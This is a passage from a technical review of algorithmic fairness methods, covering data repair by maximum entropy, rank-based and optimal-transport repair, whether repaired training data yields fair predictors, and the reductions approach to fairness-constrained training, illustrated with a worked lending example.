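The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that adds the least information beyond the stated constraints. The solution has the form p*(r) ∝ q(r) exp(λ·r), where r lists the record's attributes as zeros and ones and λ has one number per attribute. Celis and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find λ in time polynomial in the number of attributes, even though the number of possible records grows exponentially with that number.

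"Minimal" here refers to the divergence from the prior, not from the original data, and the prior already differs from the data because of the reweighting and mixing. In the experiments on Adult and small COMPAS, the KL divergence between the repaired and original data was higher than for most rival methods. *Demographic Parity* (2023) stays closer to the data by proposing the observed distribution as the natural reference, but its solution usually has no closed form and must be computed iteratively.

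In the original worked data, the odds of a positive label in group A are 21 times as high for a high scorer as for a low scorer. Mixing in the uniform distribution with C = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, reduces this ratio to about 3.3. The final step cannot restore the original ratio, because adjusting each attribute's average separately leaves the ratio as it is in the prior. Celis and colleagues describe their choice of C as arbitrary. A smaller C would preserve more of the relation between score and label but, as the next formula shows, would weaken their guarantee.

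Their lower bound on the statistical rate of the repaired data is

τ′ = τ − 4δ(1 + τ) / (C + 4δ)

where δ is the largest change, in either group, to the joint probability of that group and the label in question between the prior and the final distribution. The formula explains why the guarantee is so much weaker on Adult (0.23) than on small COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute (0.85), although the observed rates were close to 1 on both. On Adult the final step moved the distribution further from the prior. With τ = 1 and C = 0.5, a δ of 1 percentage point gives 0.85, and one of just under 8 points gives 0.23. At 12.5 points the formula would guarantee nothing.

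The bound has little practical use as a certificate. It depends on δ, which is unknown until the repair is complete, and by then a user can calculate the statistical rate exactly from the same joint probabilities that determine δ. Its value is theoretical, since it shows that the repaired labels stay nearly fair whenever the final step changes the prior only slightly.

### Moving the features to a common distribution

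The methods described so far aim for parity in the labels. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) leave the labels unchanged and change the features until they no longer reveal the group. For a numerical feature, they find each person's rank within their own group and replace the value with the median, across groups, of the values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint of the two values.

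In an invented example, test scores average 550 for women, with a standard deviation of 100, and 400 for men, with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both of them 625. The repaired scores have the same distribution in both groups, and everyone keeps their rank within their group. Like the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, the procedure ranks people only against their own group.

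If all the features together have the same distribution in both groups, any predictor that uses only those features selects both groups at the same rate, regardless of its algorithm or the label it predicts. Repairing the labels cannot guarantee this. Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which does not always make the joint distributions match. Suppose that income and exam score each have the same distribution in both groups, but rise together in group A and move in opposite directions in group B. The separate repairs would change nothing, and the two values in combination would still help identify the group. The method also cannot repair unordered categories, such as postcodes, because it needs values that can be ranked. Feldman and colleagues therefore dropped unordered categories from their experiments.

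*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) repairs all numerical features jointly. It uses optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. The target is the *Wasserstein barycenter*, the distribution that minimizes this average across the groups, weighted by group size. This combines both notions of minimal distortion, because the distance between the distributions equals the average change to individual records under the optimal plan.

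In the worked data, let a low score be 0 and a high score be 1. The barycenter gives 40% of people a score of 0, 30% a score of 0.6 and 30% a score of 1. To reach it, the repair lowers half of A's 360 high scorers to 0.6 and raises 120 of B's 280 low scorers to 0.6, so 300 people receive a new score. Since people in the same group with the same score look identical, the repair has to choose at random whose scores to change.

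Del Barrio and colleagues recognize that randomness is essential when many people share a value. A deterministic alternative would move each person to the average of their possible destinations. In the worked data, A's scores would then become 0 and 0.8, and B's would become 0.26 and 1. No value would occur in both groups, so the repaired score would reveal everyone's group. To avoid this, del Barrio and colleagues split each record into several weighted copies, one for each destination.

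The size of the moves also limits the loss of accuracy. If the probability of a positive label changes by at most K per unit of change in the features, the lowest achievable error rises by at most 2√2·K times the square root of the average squared move. In the worked data, K is 0.625 and the average squared move is 0.072, so the bound is 47 percentage points, while the actual loss is 9. The barycenter minimizes this bound, which supports using it as the target, but the bound is too loose to predict how much accuracy a repair will lose.

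### Partial repair

Full repair can remove a lot of useful information, so Feldman and colleagues also propose moving each value only a fraction λ of the way to its target, a procedure they call *geometric repair*. It preserves ranks, and the distance between each group's original and repaired distributions is exactly λ times the distance under full repair. (In a second version, values move through the ranks of the different groups instead of along the number line. That version may change the order of people within a group, and the claim that it improves fairness steadily is only a conjecture.)

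Moving the groups closer together does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart. Del Barrio and colleagues give the example of one group spread evenly between K and K + 1 and another spread evenly between −K − 1 and −K. With K = 5, a repair of 90% still leaves no overlap, so a predictor can identify everyone's group without error. In the worked data, at λ = 0.5, the people from A who are moving towards 0.6 have reached 0.8 and those from B have reached 0.3. A rule that accepts everyone with at least 0.8 still selects 60% of A and 30% of B. For any λ below 1, a suitable cutoff can produce the same selection rates.

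Del Barrio and colleagues propose *random repair*, in which each person receives the full repair with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original values. The total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions is then at most 1 − λ, and so is the gap in selection rates for any predictor that uses only the repaired features. At λ = 0.9, the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points.

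With random repair, this guarantee means giving up consistency between individuals, since two people with identical records may receive different repaired records by chance. Whether random repair distorts the data more than geometric repair depends on how distortion is measured. If it is measured by the absolute size of each change, both methods have the same expected distortion, λ times that of full repair. If it is measured by the squared size, the expected distortion is λ² times that of full repair for geometric repair and λ times for random repair, so at λ = 0.5 random repair distorts the data twice as much.

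### New applicants and synthetic records

A transport plan computed from a sample gives repaired values only for the people in that sample, not for a new applicant whose values fall between theirs. Recomputing the plan for each new applicant would be slow. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, extend the plan to a smooth map that covers every possible value and preserves a multidimensional version of rank order. They tested it on simulated data and on German credit records. The extension assumes that future applicants come from the same distribution as the sample, and choosing the right map still requires knowing each applicant's group. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) removes the need to know the group by constructing one map for everybody, which achieves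 a partial repair.

All these repairs take the transport cost as given. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026), which addresses matching members of two populations, proposes several methods, one of which learns a cost function that makes the lowest-cost plan fair. This is convenient for matching new samples, but it would be unsuitable for data repair, because a cost function chosen to give the fair plan a low cost no longer measures how much the plan changes people's records.

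Other recent methods generate entirely new records, as the maximum-entropy method does. *FairTabGen* (2025) produces synthetic health data from small samples and is designed to match the original distribution while satisfying fairness constraints. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) builds tables with decision trees and reduces the dependence between the label and the protected attribute.

Individual distortion has no meaning for synthetic data, because no synthetic record belongs to a particular person. Closeness to a real record can even be a fault, since it may mean that the generator has memorized someone's data. *TABFAIRGDT* therefore checks whether its synthetic records are closer to real ones than real records are to each other. A score below 1 would indicate copying, and the average score was 1.02. Like the random draw in Calmon and colleagues' thought experiment, synthetic data discard the link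 to individuals. This is harmless, and sometimes desirable, if the records are used only to train a model, but it is unacceptable if the repair also replaces the data of an applicant being assessed.

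## Whether fair training data yields a fair predictor

The repairs described so far make training data fair, usually by giving both groups the same base rate, but decisions about applicants depend on the predictor's output. In their information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, Defrance and colleagues write that the repair by Calmon and colleagues guarantees the fairness of the data set, "not the model outcome". The sheet for that repair is also tagged "Fairness Guaranteed", so someone who searches by tag may miss the qualification.

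Calmon and colleagues give a valid argument from fair data to fair predictions, but it depends on four premises, and a user of repaired data often cannot satisfy them all.

### From repaired labels to predictions

Write x̂ for a person's repaired features and ŷ for the repaired label. The share of group g that a predictor accepts is then

P(accept | g) = Σ P(accept | x̂, g) P(x̂ | g)

where the sum runs over all combinations of features. Suppose that the predictor accepts people with exactly the probability that their repaired label is positive. The sum becomes

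Σ P(ŷ = 1 | x̂, g) P(x̂ | g) = P(ŷ = 1 | g)

which is the group's base rate in the repaired data. The repair has made that rate nearly equal across groups, so the selection rates are nearly equal too. The argument assumes that:

- the predictor reproduces the label probabilities of the repaired data;
- the predictor receives the protected attribute, or else the repaired features carry all of the group's influence on the label;
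- future applicants' features undergo the same repair before they reach the predictor;
- the future population has the same distribution as the past one.

Calmon and colleagues assume that the predictor reproduces the probabilities in the repaired data so that they can set aside the issue of model accuracy. But the assumption also specifies how the predictor turns an accurate estimate into a decision. If 70% of the repaired records with certain features are positive, their predictor accepts 70% of such applicants at random, whereas an ordinary classifier accepts all of them.

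The alternative for a group-blind predictor is also demanding. Such a predictor can learn only P(ŷ = 1 | x̂), averaged over the groups. The argument still holds if this probability is the same in both groups for every x̂, so that the group adds no information about the label once the features are known. To ensure this, Calmon and colleagues let the repaired label depend on the original record only through the repaired features. This makes the optimization problem non-convex, and they suggest two ways to handle it. One keeps the original relation between features and label and looks only for new features. This is optimal for the divergence and lets the user train the predictor on the original records, but there may be no repair that meets the other limits. The other alternates between adjusting the features and adjusting their relation to the label, and may reach only a local optimum.

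In the worked data, keeping the original relation drastically affects individuals. Only 50 of the 520 low scorers (9.6%) are positive. The repair redraws each label from the repaired score alone, so a positive low scorer whose score stays low has only a 9.6% chance of keeping that label. The limit of 0.2 on label changes, which was enough to equalize the base rates in the previous section, would forbid this.

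### Reweighting the worked data

Reweighting gives both groups a weighted base rate of 40%. The next table shows the shares of A and B that three predictors would select after training on the reweighted data. One column is for an imaginary population with the reweighted proportions, and the other is for real future applicants, who resemble the original 1,000.

| Predictor | Imaginary reweighted population, A and B | Real applicants, A and B |
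|---|---|---|
| Accepts at random with the reweighted probability, knows the group | 40% and 40% | 43.5% and 33.3% |
| Accepts at random with the reweighted probability, group-blind | 43.4% and 34.9% | 47.0% and 28.9% |
| Most accurate rule | 54% and 40% | 60% and 30% |

Parity holds only when all four premises hold, for a randomizing predictor that uses group membership and is applied to the reweighted population. This predictor accepts 66.7% of high scorers and 8.7% of low scorers in A, and 80% and 13.3% in B. High scorers make up 54% of A and 40% of B in the reweighted data, but 60% and 30% of real applicants. In A, for example, 360 high scorers will apply, although their weights add up to 324. Among real applicants, the same acceptance probabilities therefore give acceptance rates of 43.5% in A and 33.3% in B, a statistical rate of 0.77. The lender cannot apply the weights to applicants,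 because each weight depends on a label that is not yet known.

Most learning algorithms are designed to find the most accurate rule, and reweighting does not change that rule, because high scorers in both groups are still more likely than not to be positive and low scorers are not. The selection rates therefore stay at 60% for A and 30% for B. A single cutoff for both groups can equalize the rates only by accepting or rejecting everybody. Ranked by reweighted probability of being positive, B's high scorers come first, followed by A's high scorers, B's low scorers and A's low scorers, so the other possible cutoffs select 0% of A and 30% of B, 60% of A and 30% of B, or 60% of A and 100% of B.

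Relabelling avoids one of these problems because it does not change the scores. A randomizing predictor that knows the group would select 40% of real applicants from both groups. But the most accurate rule on the relabelled data is still to accept all high scorers, so it also selects 60% of one group and 30% of the other. This happens because a base rate is an average of label probabilities, while an ordinary classifier's selection rate is the share of people whose probability exceeds one half. The two rates are close only if the features nearly determine the label.

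One could require the predictor to randomize, but if it used the reweighted probabilities and each applicant's group, its expected accuracy on real applicants would be 70.4%, compared with 82% for the most accurate rule. It could also give different decisions to two applicants with identical records.

### Rare groups and changing populations

Even a predictor that meets the other premises depends on the future resembling the past. If the share of high scorers in B fell from 30% to 20% next year, the randomizing predictor trained on relabelled data would select 31.4% of B but still 40% of A.

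If the population stays the same, the remaining difference is sampling error. The finite-sample theorem of Calmon and colleagues from the previous section covers this case, and its proof contains an explicit bound. If each repaired label rate is within a fraction ε of its target on the training data, then with probability 1 − β the rate among new people from the same source, after repair, lies between (1 − ε)e^(−h) and (1 + ε)e^h times the target, where

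h = √( 3 [ln(1/β) + m ln(e(n + m)/m)] / (nc) )

Here n is the number of training records, m is the number of possible kinds of record, and c is the share of the rarest combination of group and repaired label. Because c is in the denominator, making the rarest combination ten times rarer means the same precision takes more than ten times as many records.

The worked data have eight kinds of record (two groups, two scores and two labels). After a repair to 40%, the rarest combination of group and label is a positive in B, with 16% of the records. The proof also requires an n of about 5,000 records at 95% confidence, so the theorem does not cover a data set of 1,000. Reducing h to 0.1, a relative error of about 10%, takes about 170,000 records, and would take about 2.1 million if B's repaired positives were only 1.6% of the data. The COMPAS experiment by Calmon and colleagues, with 144 kinds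 of record and about 5,000 people, does not meet the size condition either.

The actual error is usually much smaller than this bound. For 400 people, ordinary sampling error in the base rate is about 4 percentage points in either direction. The bound is loose because it covers the case where every kind of record is misrepresented at once. It is most useful as a warning about rare groups. Calmon and colleagues therefore advise merging similar records when there are many kinds and few people, and they concede that control over discrimination may be meaningless for combinations with too little data to verify it.

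### Decision trees trained on repaired data

Real data have more features than the worked example, and some combinations of features have label probabilities near one half. A repair can push these probabilities across the cutoff and so change an ordinary classifier's decisions. Celis and colleagues tested how much this helps. They split each data set into five parts and used four of them to build a repaired distribution. They then drew 10,000 training records from this distribution, trained a decision tree on them, and measured its statistical rate and accuracy on the fifth part. They repeated the draw 100 times for each of the five splits and averaged the results. They left the test records in their original form, so the experiment tests what happens when someone trains a classifier on repaired data and then applies it to ordinary applicants. Calmon and colleagues prescribe a different procedure,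 in which new cases are also repaired.

The table gives the results with gender as the protected attribute. The ranges for maximum entropy cover two versions with different target averages.

| Training data | Adult: rate in labels | Adult: rate in predictions | Adult: accuracy | Large COMPAS: rate in labels | Large COMPAS: rate in predictions | Large COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
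| Original | 0.36 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 65% |
| Reweighted | 0.97 | 0.85 | 78% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Repair by Calmon and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.97 | 77% | not feasible | not feasible | not feasible |
| Maximum entropy | 0.98 | 0.95–0.96 | 76–77% | 0.97–0.98 | 0.85–0.88 | 63% |

Training on repaired data made predictions fairer. On Adult, reweighting more than doubled the statistical rate of the predictions. But the rate in the labels was a poor guide to the rate in the predictions, especially after reweighting. With the maximum-entropy method, the rate fell less from data to predictions, but it still fell by about a tenth on the large COMPAS dataset.

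The predictor can also be fairer than its training data. On the small version of COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute, labels repaired by Calmon and colleagues' method had a rate of 0.87, and the predictions had a rate of 0.93. With race as the protected attribute, the labels had the higher rate, 0.93 compared with 0.85 for the predictions. Accuracy in that case was 58%, compared with 66% for a predictor trained on the original data.

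Celis and colleagues also tried a repair that equalized only the sizes of the groups. On the Adult dataset, the rate stayed at 0.36 in both labels and predictions, so better representation of women did not improve parity.

About 76% of the people in Adult lack the high-income label, so a rule that rejected everyone would be about 76% accurate. The tree trained on the original data was only 4 points more accurate than that rule, and the repairs lost at least half of this gain. "A loss of 3 points" therefore understates the drop, although accuracy is a crude measure here, since a rule that selects some people may be more useful than one that selects nobody. On large COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, the tree trained on reweighted data was only 41% accurate, worse than a coin toss. Reweighting should preserve group sizes, but in this run the ratio of the smallest group to the largest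 fell from 0.06 to 0.01, so the low accuracy may reflect a problem in the experiment rather than in the method.

The choice of learner also matters. When Celis and colleagues replaced the decision tree with naive Bayes, the overall pattern was similar, but the statistical rate was lower than with trees when the prior gave little weight to the uniform distribution. These effects may differ in size on other data, and Defrance and colleagues cite recent criticism of Adult and COMPAS as inappropriate for benchmarking bias mitigation.

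### Repaired features that are independent of the group

The argument from data to predictor becomes much stronger if the repair makes the features, taken together, independent of the group. As the previous section noted, any predictor that uses only such features selects both groups at the same rate. The proof takes one line, where S is the set of feature combinations that the predictor accepts:

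P(x̂ ∈ S | A) = P(x̂ ∈ S | B)

The proof makes no assumption about how the learner chose S, so it also covers new features that a user calculates from the repaired ones. The predictor no longer has to reproduce label probabilities or make random predictions, and it does not need the protected attribute.

The optimal transport repair in the previous section has this property. In the worked data, 71.7% of people with a repaired score of 1 are positive, compared with 47.9% of those with 0.6 and 10.4% of those with 0. The most accurate group-blind rule therefore accepts only those with a score of 1. It selects 30% of each group and is 73% accurate.

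Two of the original premises are still needed, and both are easy to violate without noticing. First, the applicants' scores must be repaired, which requires knowing each applicant's group even though the predictor is group-blind. If the user applies the rule to the original scores instead, every high scorer has a score of 1 and the selection rates are again 60% and 30%. Second, the future population must match the past one.

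The user must not add other information either. If the predictor receives the group alongside the repaired score, it can learn that a score of 0.6 means a 75% chance of a positive label in A and a 7% chance in B. The most accurate rule then accepts people with that score in A and rejects them in B, which restores the selection rates of 60% and 30%. Any outside feature that reveals the group could have a similar effect.

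The guarantee also covers only demographic parity. The rule that selects 30% of each group accepts 45% of A's positives and 80% of B's, because it rejects half of A's high scorers at random and none of B's. The equal opportunity gap goes from 10 points in A's favour to 35 points in B's favour.

### What parity costs in accuracy

Under demographic parity, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the error rates of the two groups then add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This holds for all predictors and all *representations*, which are transformed versions of the features, such as repaired data or the internal features of a neural network.

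Let s be the selection rate in both groups. If a rule selects 30% of a group in which 50% are positive, it must wrongly reject at least 20% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and s. In the worked data, the two error rates add up to at least |50% − s| + |s − 25%|, which is never less than 25%, so at least one group has an error rate of 12.5% or more. If the selection rates may differ by d percentage points, the same reasoning gives a minimum sum of 25 − d points.

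This bound does not constrain the available predictors. The most accurate rule has error rates of 20% in A and 15% in B, which already add up to 35%. After the transport repair, the rates are 35% and 15%. The bound becomes important as the features improve. With perfect information about every applicant, an unconstrained predictor would make no errors, but one that satisfied parity could be at most 90% accurate. It would reach 90% by selecting half of each group, including 100 people in B whose label is negative.

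Zhao and Gordon note that the bound gives both groups' errors equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes. Overall accuracy can therefore be high while a small minority has a high error rate. They also prove that a fair representation brings the groups' error rates close together if the best decision functions for the two groups are similar. The worked data do not meet this condition after the transport repair, because a score of 0.6 means something very different in A and in B.

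These limits apply to every method that achieves demographic parity, so they don't count against data repair in particular. They also measure error against the recorded labels, so they reflect a real loss of accuracy only to the extent that those labels are correct.

### Whether independence asks for too much

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, raise an objection specific to data repair. Parity requires the predictions to be independent of the group, while repair imposes the stronger condition that all the features be independent of it. They measure dependence with the *Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation*, the highest correlation achievable between any function of one variable and any function of the other. It is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if one determines the other. A prediction is a function of the features, so its HGR correlation with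 the group cannot exceed that of the features. Reducing the features' correlation to zero may therefore remove more useful information than parity requires.

The worked data, with its single score, does not show this problem. No rule based on score and group can be more than 73% accurate while selecting equal shares of both groups, and the transport repair reaches that limit. With two features, the waste can be large. In a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, 60% of A and 30% of B have a high exam score, while 30% of A and 60% of B have long work experience. The two features are independent within each group, and the label is positive for anyone who has at least one. The base rate is then 72% in both groups, so a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity without any repair.

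However, the features still reveal the group. Suppose someone repairs each feature separately by rank, as Feldman and colleagues proposed, and breaks ties at random. The repaired features are independent of the group, but some people with positive labels now have the same records as people with negative labels. No group-blind predictor trained on the repaired features can be more than 88% accurate. The repair lowers the maximum accuracy by 12 points without improving parity.

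Sohn and colleagues therefore tailor the repair to a particular prediction task. While computing the repair, they train an *upstream* predictor on the repaired data in the ordinary way, without the group as an input. They choose the repair to minimize this predictor's loss plus λ times the HGR correlation between its predictions and the group, subject to limits δ_X and δ_Y on the changes to features and labels. The repaired features may still reveal the group in ways that the upstream predictor does not use.

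This gives up the universal guarantee, because a downstream learner might use exactly those traces of the group that the upstream predictor ignored. Sohn and colleagues prove conditions under which fairness nevertheless carries over. Let F be the reduction in a predictor's HGR correlation with the group, from training on the original data to training on the repaired data. Their theorem states that

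F(downstream) ≥ F(upstream) − U − d − C/λ

U is how much more the upstream learner's predictor depended on the group than the downstream learner's did before the repair. The term d = √(2 − 2ρ) measures disagreement between the two predictors on the repaired data, where ρ is the HGR correlation between their outputs. C grows with the permitted changes to features and labels, and with any accuracy advantage the upstream learner had on the original data.

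The theorem assumes that the upstream hypothesis class contains every rule available to the downstream learner and that both learners minimize the same loss. The loss and the predictors must also be *Lipschitz*, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. As with the transport repair, applicants' features must also undergo the repair, and the population must stay the same.

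A large neural network can approximate any continuous rule, so the assumption about hypothesis classes is reasonable for many downstream learners. Decision trees are a problem, as Sohn and colleagues acknowledge, because their outputs jump at each split. Turning a continuous score into a decision to accept or reject also creates a jump. Downstream learners often minimize different losses, though Sohn and colleagues expect this to have little effect.

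The term d is a greater obstacle. In the worked data, the unconstrained rule's decisions have a correlation of 0.29 with the group, so no repair can reduce the dependence by more than 0.29. The theorem therefore guarantees a downstream improvement only if d is below 0.29, even if U and C/λ are zero. If both predictors select about 40% of people, this means they can disagree on only about 2% of them.

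Sohn and colleagues also derive a sufficient condition that replaces d with the two predictors' distances from the repaired labels. To meet this condition in the worked data, two equally accurate predictors would each have to match those labels for about 99.5% of people. The best rule based on the score matches only 82% of the original labels, so the repair would have to change most of the labels that contradict the score. Sohn and colleagues recommend changing labels when the prediction task is difficult, and note that doing so makes predictions of the true labels less accurate.

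For demographic parity, arithmetic gives a more useful bound. If the downstream and upstream predictors disagree on 5% of each group, their selection rates for that group differ by at most 5 points. If the upstream predictor has exact parity, the downstream gap is then at most 10 points, compared with 30 for the unconstrained rule. But both this bound and the theorem depend on how much the predictors disagree, which nobody knows until the downstream predictor exists. Anyone with the group data can then measure its selection rates directly.

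The practical case for the tailored repair therefore rests on experiments. Sohn and colleagues trained five kinds of learner on repaired versions of Adult and two data sets from the American Community Survey. Their repair generally achieved a slightly better balance between accuracy and parity than four other pre-processing methods. Fairness and accuracy varied less across learners when the researchers left out boosted trees, which fits the role of the Lipschitz condition. On the survey data set with the hardest prediction task, changing the labels as well as the features also made the learners' results more alike. But repairs that ignored the prediction task were about as consistent across learners as the tailored one. Sohn and colleagues suggest this may be because such repairs do not depend on any particular model.

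## Fairness constraints imposed during training

An in-training intervention, unlike a data repair, acts directly on the predictor's selection rates. Agarwal and colleagues developed a general method for this, called the *reductions* method because it reduces fair classification to a series of simpler training problems. Many existing learners can solve those problems, and the finished predictor does not need the protected attribute as an input. The fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn both include the method.

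### Fairness as a set of linear limits

Write s_A and s_B for the selection rates in the two groups and s for the rate among all applicants. Demographic parity means that s_A and s_B both equal s. Agarwal and colleagues split each equation into two inequalities and allow a tolerance ε:

s_g − s ≤ ε and s − s_g ≤ ε, for each group g

Their general notation is Mμ(h) ≤ c. The vector μ(h) lists the relevant rates for a rule h, each row of the matrix M combines them into one limit, and c holds the tolerances. With two groups, demographic parity requires four limits. Group A makes up 60% of the applicants in the worked data, so s − s_B is 0.6 times the gap between the groups, and a maximum gap of 10 percentage points means setting ε = 0.06.

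Equal opportunity and equalized odds fit the same form, with rates calculated among positives or negatives only. *Predictive parity* requires the same share of positives among the accepted people in each group (under the unconstrained rule, the share is 75% in A and 66.7% in B). It does not fit the form because the denominator of that share, the number of people accepted, depends on the rule. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) gives this as the reason the method cannot handle such measures.

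Agarwal and colleagues also let the learner return a randomized classifier Q, which draws one rule from a fixed mix for each decision. Q's error and selection rates are averages of its rules' rates, weighted by how often it draws each rule. Finding the most accurate Q within the limits is therefore a linear problem in those weights, and Q can be more accurate than any single rule that meets the limits.

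### Putting a price on violations

The method attaches a price λ_k ≥ 0 to each limit and adds the charges to the error. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λ_k × (violation of limit k)

The violation is negative when Q stays within the limit. The learner chooses Q to make L small, while an opponent chooses the weights on the violations to make L large, with the total weight capped at B. If Q breaks a limit, the opponent can increase L by putting more weight on that violation. At equilibrium, neither player gains by changing their choice, and if B is large enough, Q is the most accurate randomized classifier within the limits.

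The algorithm approaches this equilibrium in rounds:

1. Set the prices, which are all equal at the start.
2. Train a rule that minimizes L at the current prices.
3. Measure that rule's violations on the training data. Raise the prices of the limits it broke relative to the others, by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation.
4. Combine all the rules found so far, with equal weight, into a randomized classifier. Calculate how much either player could still gain by switching, and stop if the amount is below a chosen tolerance ν. Otherwise return to step 2.

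Step 2 is a *cost-sensitive* classification problem, in which each training record has its own cost for acceptance and for rejection. For demographic parity, rejecting someone costs 1 if their label is positive and 0 if it is negative. Accepting someone from group g costs

1[Y = 0] + λ_g / p_g − (λ_A + λ_B)

The first term is 1 for a negative label and 0 for a positive one, p_g is the group's share of the records, and λ_g is the multiplier for the constraint on s_g − s minus the multiplier for the constraint on s − s_g. The other terms add a penalty of δ_A to each acceptance from A and δ_B to each acceptance from B, where p_A δ_A + p_B δ_B = 0. In the worked data, δ_B = −1.5 δ_A, so a penalty of 0.5 in A means a penalty of −0.75 in B.

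| Training record | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting, no surcharge | Cost of accepting, surcharge of 0.5 in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, negative | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, positive | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| B, negative | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The learner needs only these costs and the features, regardless of which fairness measure or protected attribute produced the costs. A learner that accepts weighted records can also solve the problem, because the costs can be converted into weights.

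### Solving the worked data set

Suppose first that the rules can use both group and score. In the first round the equal penalties cancel out, and the learner accepts every high scorer. The 30-point gap raises the penalty on A, but the learner returns the same rule until the penalty reaches 0.5, where accepting and rejecting a high scorer from A both have an average loss of 0.75. Just above 0.5, the learner rejects all of A's high scorers and keeps B's, so it selects 0% of A and 30% of B. This reverses the gap, and the penalty falls.

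The algorithm therefore switches between two rules, one that accepts all high scorers (82% accuracy) and one that accepts only B's high scorers (64%). For exact parity, it uses each rule half of the time, so it accepts half of A's high scorers and all of B's. This selects 30% of each group with 73% accuracy. For a 10-point gap in selection rates, it uses the first rule two-thirds of the time, which selects 40% of A and 30% of B with 76% accuracy.

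If the rules can use only the score, the surcharge on A and the discount on B partly cancel out among people with the same score. The learner accepts every high scorer until the surcharge reaches 1.22, and then rejects everybody. A gap of 10 points requires using the rule that rejects everybody two-thirds of the time, and exact parity requires using it all the time.

| Limit on the gap | Group visible: selection in A and B | Group visible: accuracy | Group-blind: selection in A and B | Group-blind: accuracy |
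|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 30% | 82% | 60% and 30% | 82% |
| 10 points | 40% and 30% | 76% | 20% and 10% | 67.3% |
| Exact parity | 30% and 30% | 73% | 0% and 0% | 60% |

Removing one point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 points when the group is visible and by 0.73 points when it is hidden. A group-blind rule can equalize the selection rates only by treating high and low scorers alike, which makes the score useless. The optimal transport repair also reached parity at 73% accuracy, but it required each applicant's group to repair the score. The 13-point difference therefore comes from the information available at the time of decision.

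A limit on the gap can also have the unwelcome effect of reducing the number of people accepted. The group-blind solution with a 10-point gap meets the limit this way, selecting 20% of A and 10% of B, so its statistical rate is still 0.5. The four-fifths rule, which is also linear (0.8 s_A − s_B ≤ 0), leads to a different solution. With the group visible, the best rule accepts all high scorers and about a quarter of B's low scorers. It selects 60% of A and 48% of B, with an accuracy of 75.8%. The best group-blind rule accepts all high scorers and 47% of low scorers, with an accuracy of 62.1%.

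Requiring equal opportunity lowers accuracy by only 2 points if the rule can use group membership, the same as the post-processing adjustment described earlier. A group-blind rule can satisfy the requirement exactly only by treating high and low scorers alike, so its accuracy again falls to 60%.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let n be the number of training records and n_g the number from group g. Let Q* be the most accurate randomized classifier, among all mixes of rules in the hypothesis class, that satisfies demographic parity exactly on the true distribution. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm returns a classifier Q̂ for which

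error(Q̂) ≤ error(Q*) + Õ(n^(−α))

|P(accept | g) − P(accept)| ≤ Õ(n_g^(−α)) for every group g

Both statements hold for the population that supplied the records. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent α is 1/2 for most hypothesis classes, including linear rules with bounded weights and neural networks, so halving the statistical error takes four times as many records. Any tolerance the user allows adds to the second bound. For equalized odds, the statistical error depends on the number of records with the same group and label.

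This guarantee applies to the predictor and covers both accuracy and fairness, which no theorem about repaired labels does. But it compares the predictor only with the best fair mix of rules in the chosen hypothesis class. If that class contains only linear rules and the relation between features and label is far from linear, the predictor can meet the guarantee and still be inaccurate.

In addition to sampling error, capping the Lagrange multipliers at B and stopping the algorithm at tolerance ν add at most (1 + 2ν)/B to the violation. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, this is about 1 percentage point, but the bound on the number of rounds is about 2.6 billion. The algorithm can stop much sooner because it checks its progress in every round. In the worked example with the group visible, the equilibrium multiplier is only 0.5, so any larger cap allows the exact solution.

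### The conditions behind the theorem

The first condition is that the groups are large. To allow for sampling error, the theorem requires a tolerance in the training limits of at least C′(n_g^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2)), with α = 1/2. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, C′ must be at least 3.7, so the tolerance for B in the worked data is at least 30 points. The unconstrained rule selects B at a rate only 18 points below the overall rate, so it would already pass. Reducing the tolerance to 1 point would take about 900,000 records.

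These constants are large because the proof covers every hypothesis class. Only 16 different rules can be built from group and score. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 16 at once gives margins of 7.7 points for the selection rate in A and 9.5 points in B, and the same margins hold for any mix of the rules. With these margins, the true gap could still be 17 points larger than the gap in the training data.

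The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best rule in every round. This is easy with 16 rules, but finding the best linear rule is computationally hard in general. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used standard logistic regression and boosted decision trees. These learners minimize a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes, so the theorem does not strictly cover the resulting classifiers. If a learner were guaranteed to come within a known margin of the best rule, one could add that margin to the bound, but these learners generally have no such guarantee.

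As with data repair, the guarantee also depends on future applicants resembling past ones. If the share of high scorers in B fell to 20%, as in the earlier example, the rule that had exact parity on past applicants would select 30% of A and 20% of B, and only retraining would correct the penalties set during training.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a randomized classifier. The exact solution rejects 180 of A's 360 high scorers at random, although their records are identical to those of the 180 it accepts. A rejected applicant could reapply and be accepted. The lender also has to make a separate draw for each applicant, because drawing one rule for a whole year's applications would produce a gap of 30 points, in favour of A or B depending on the draw.

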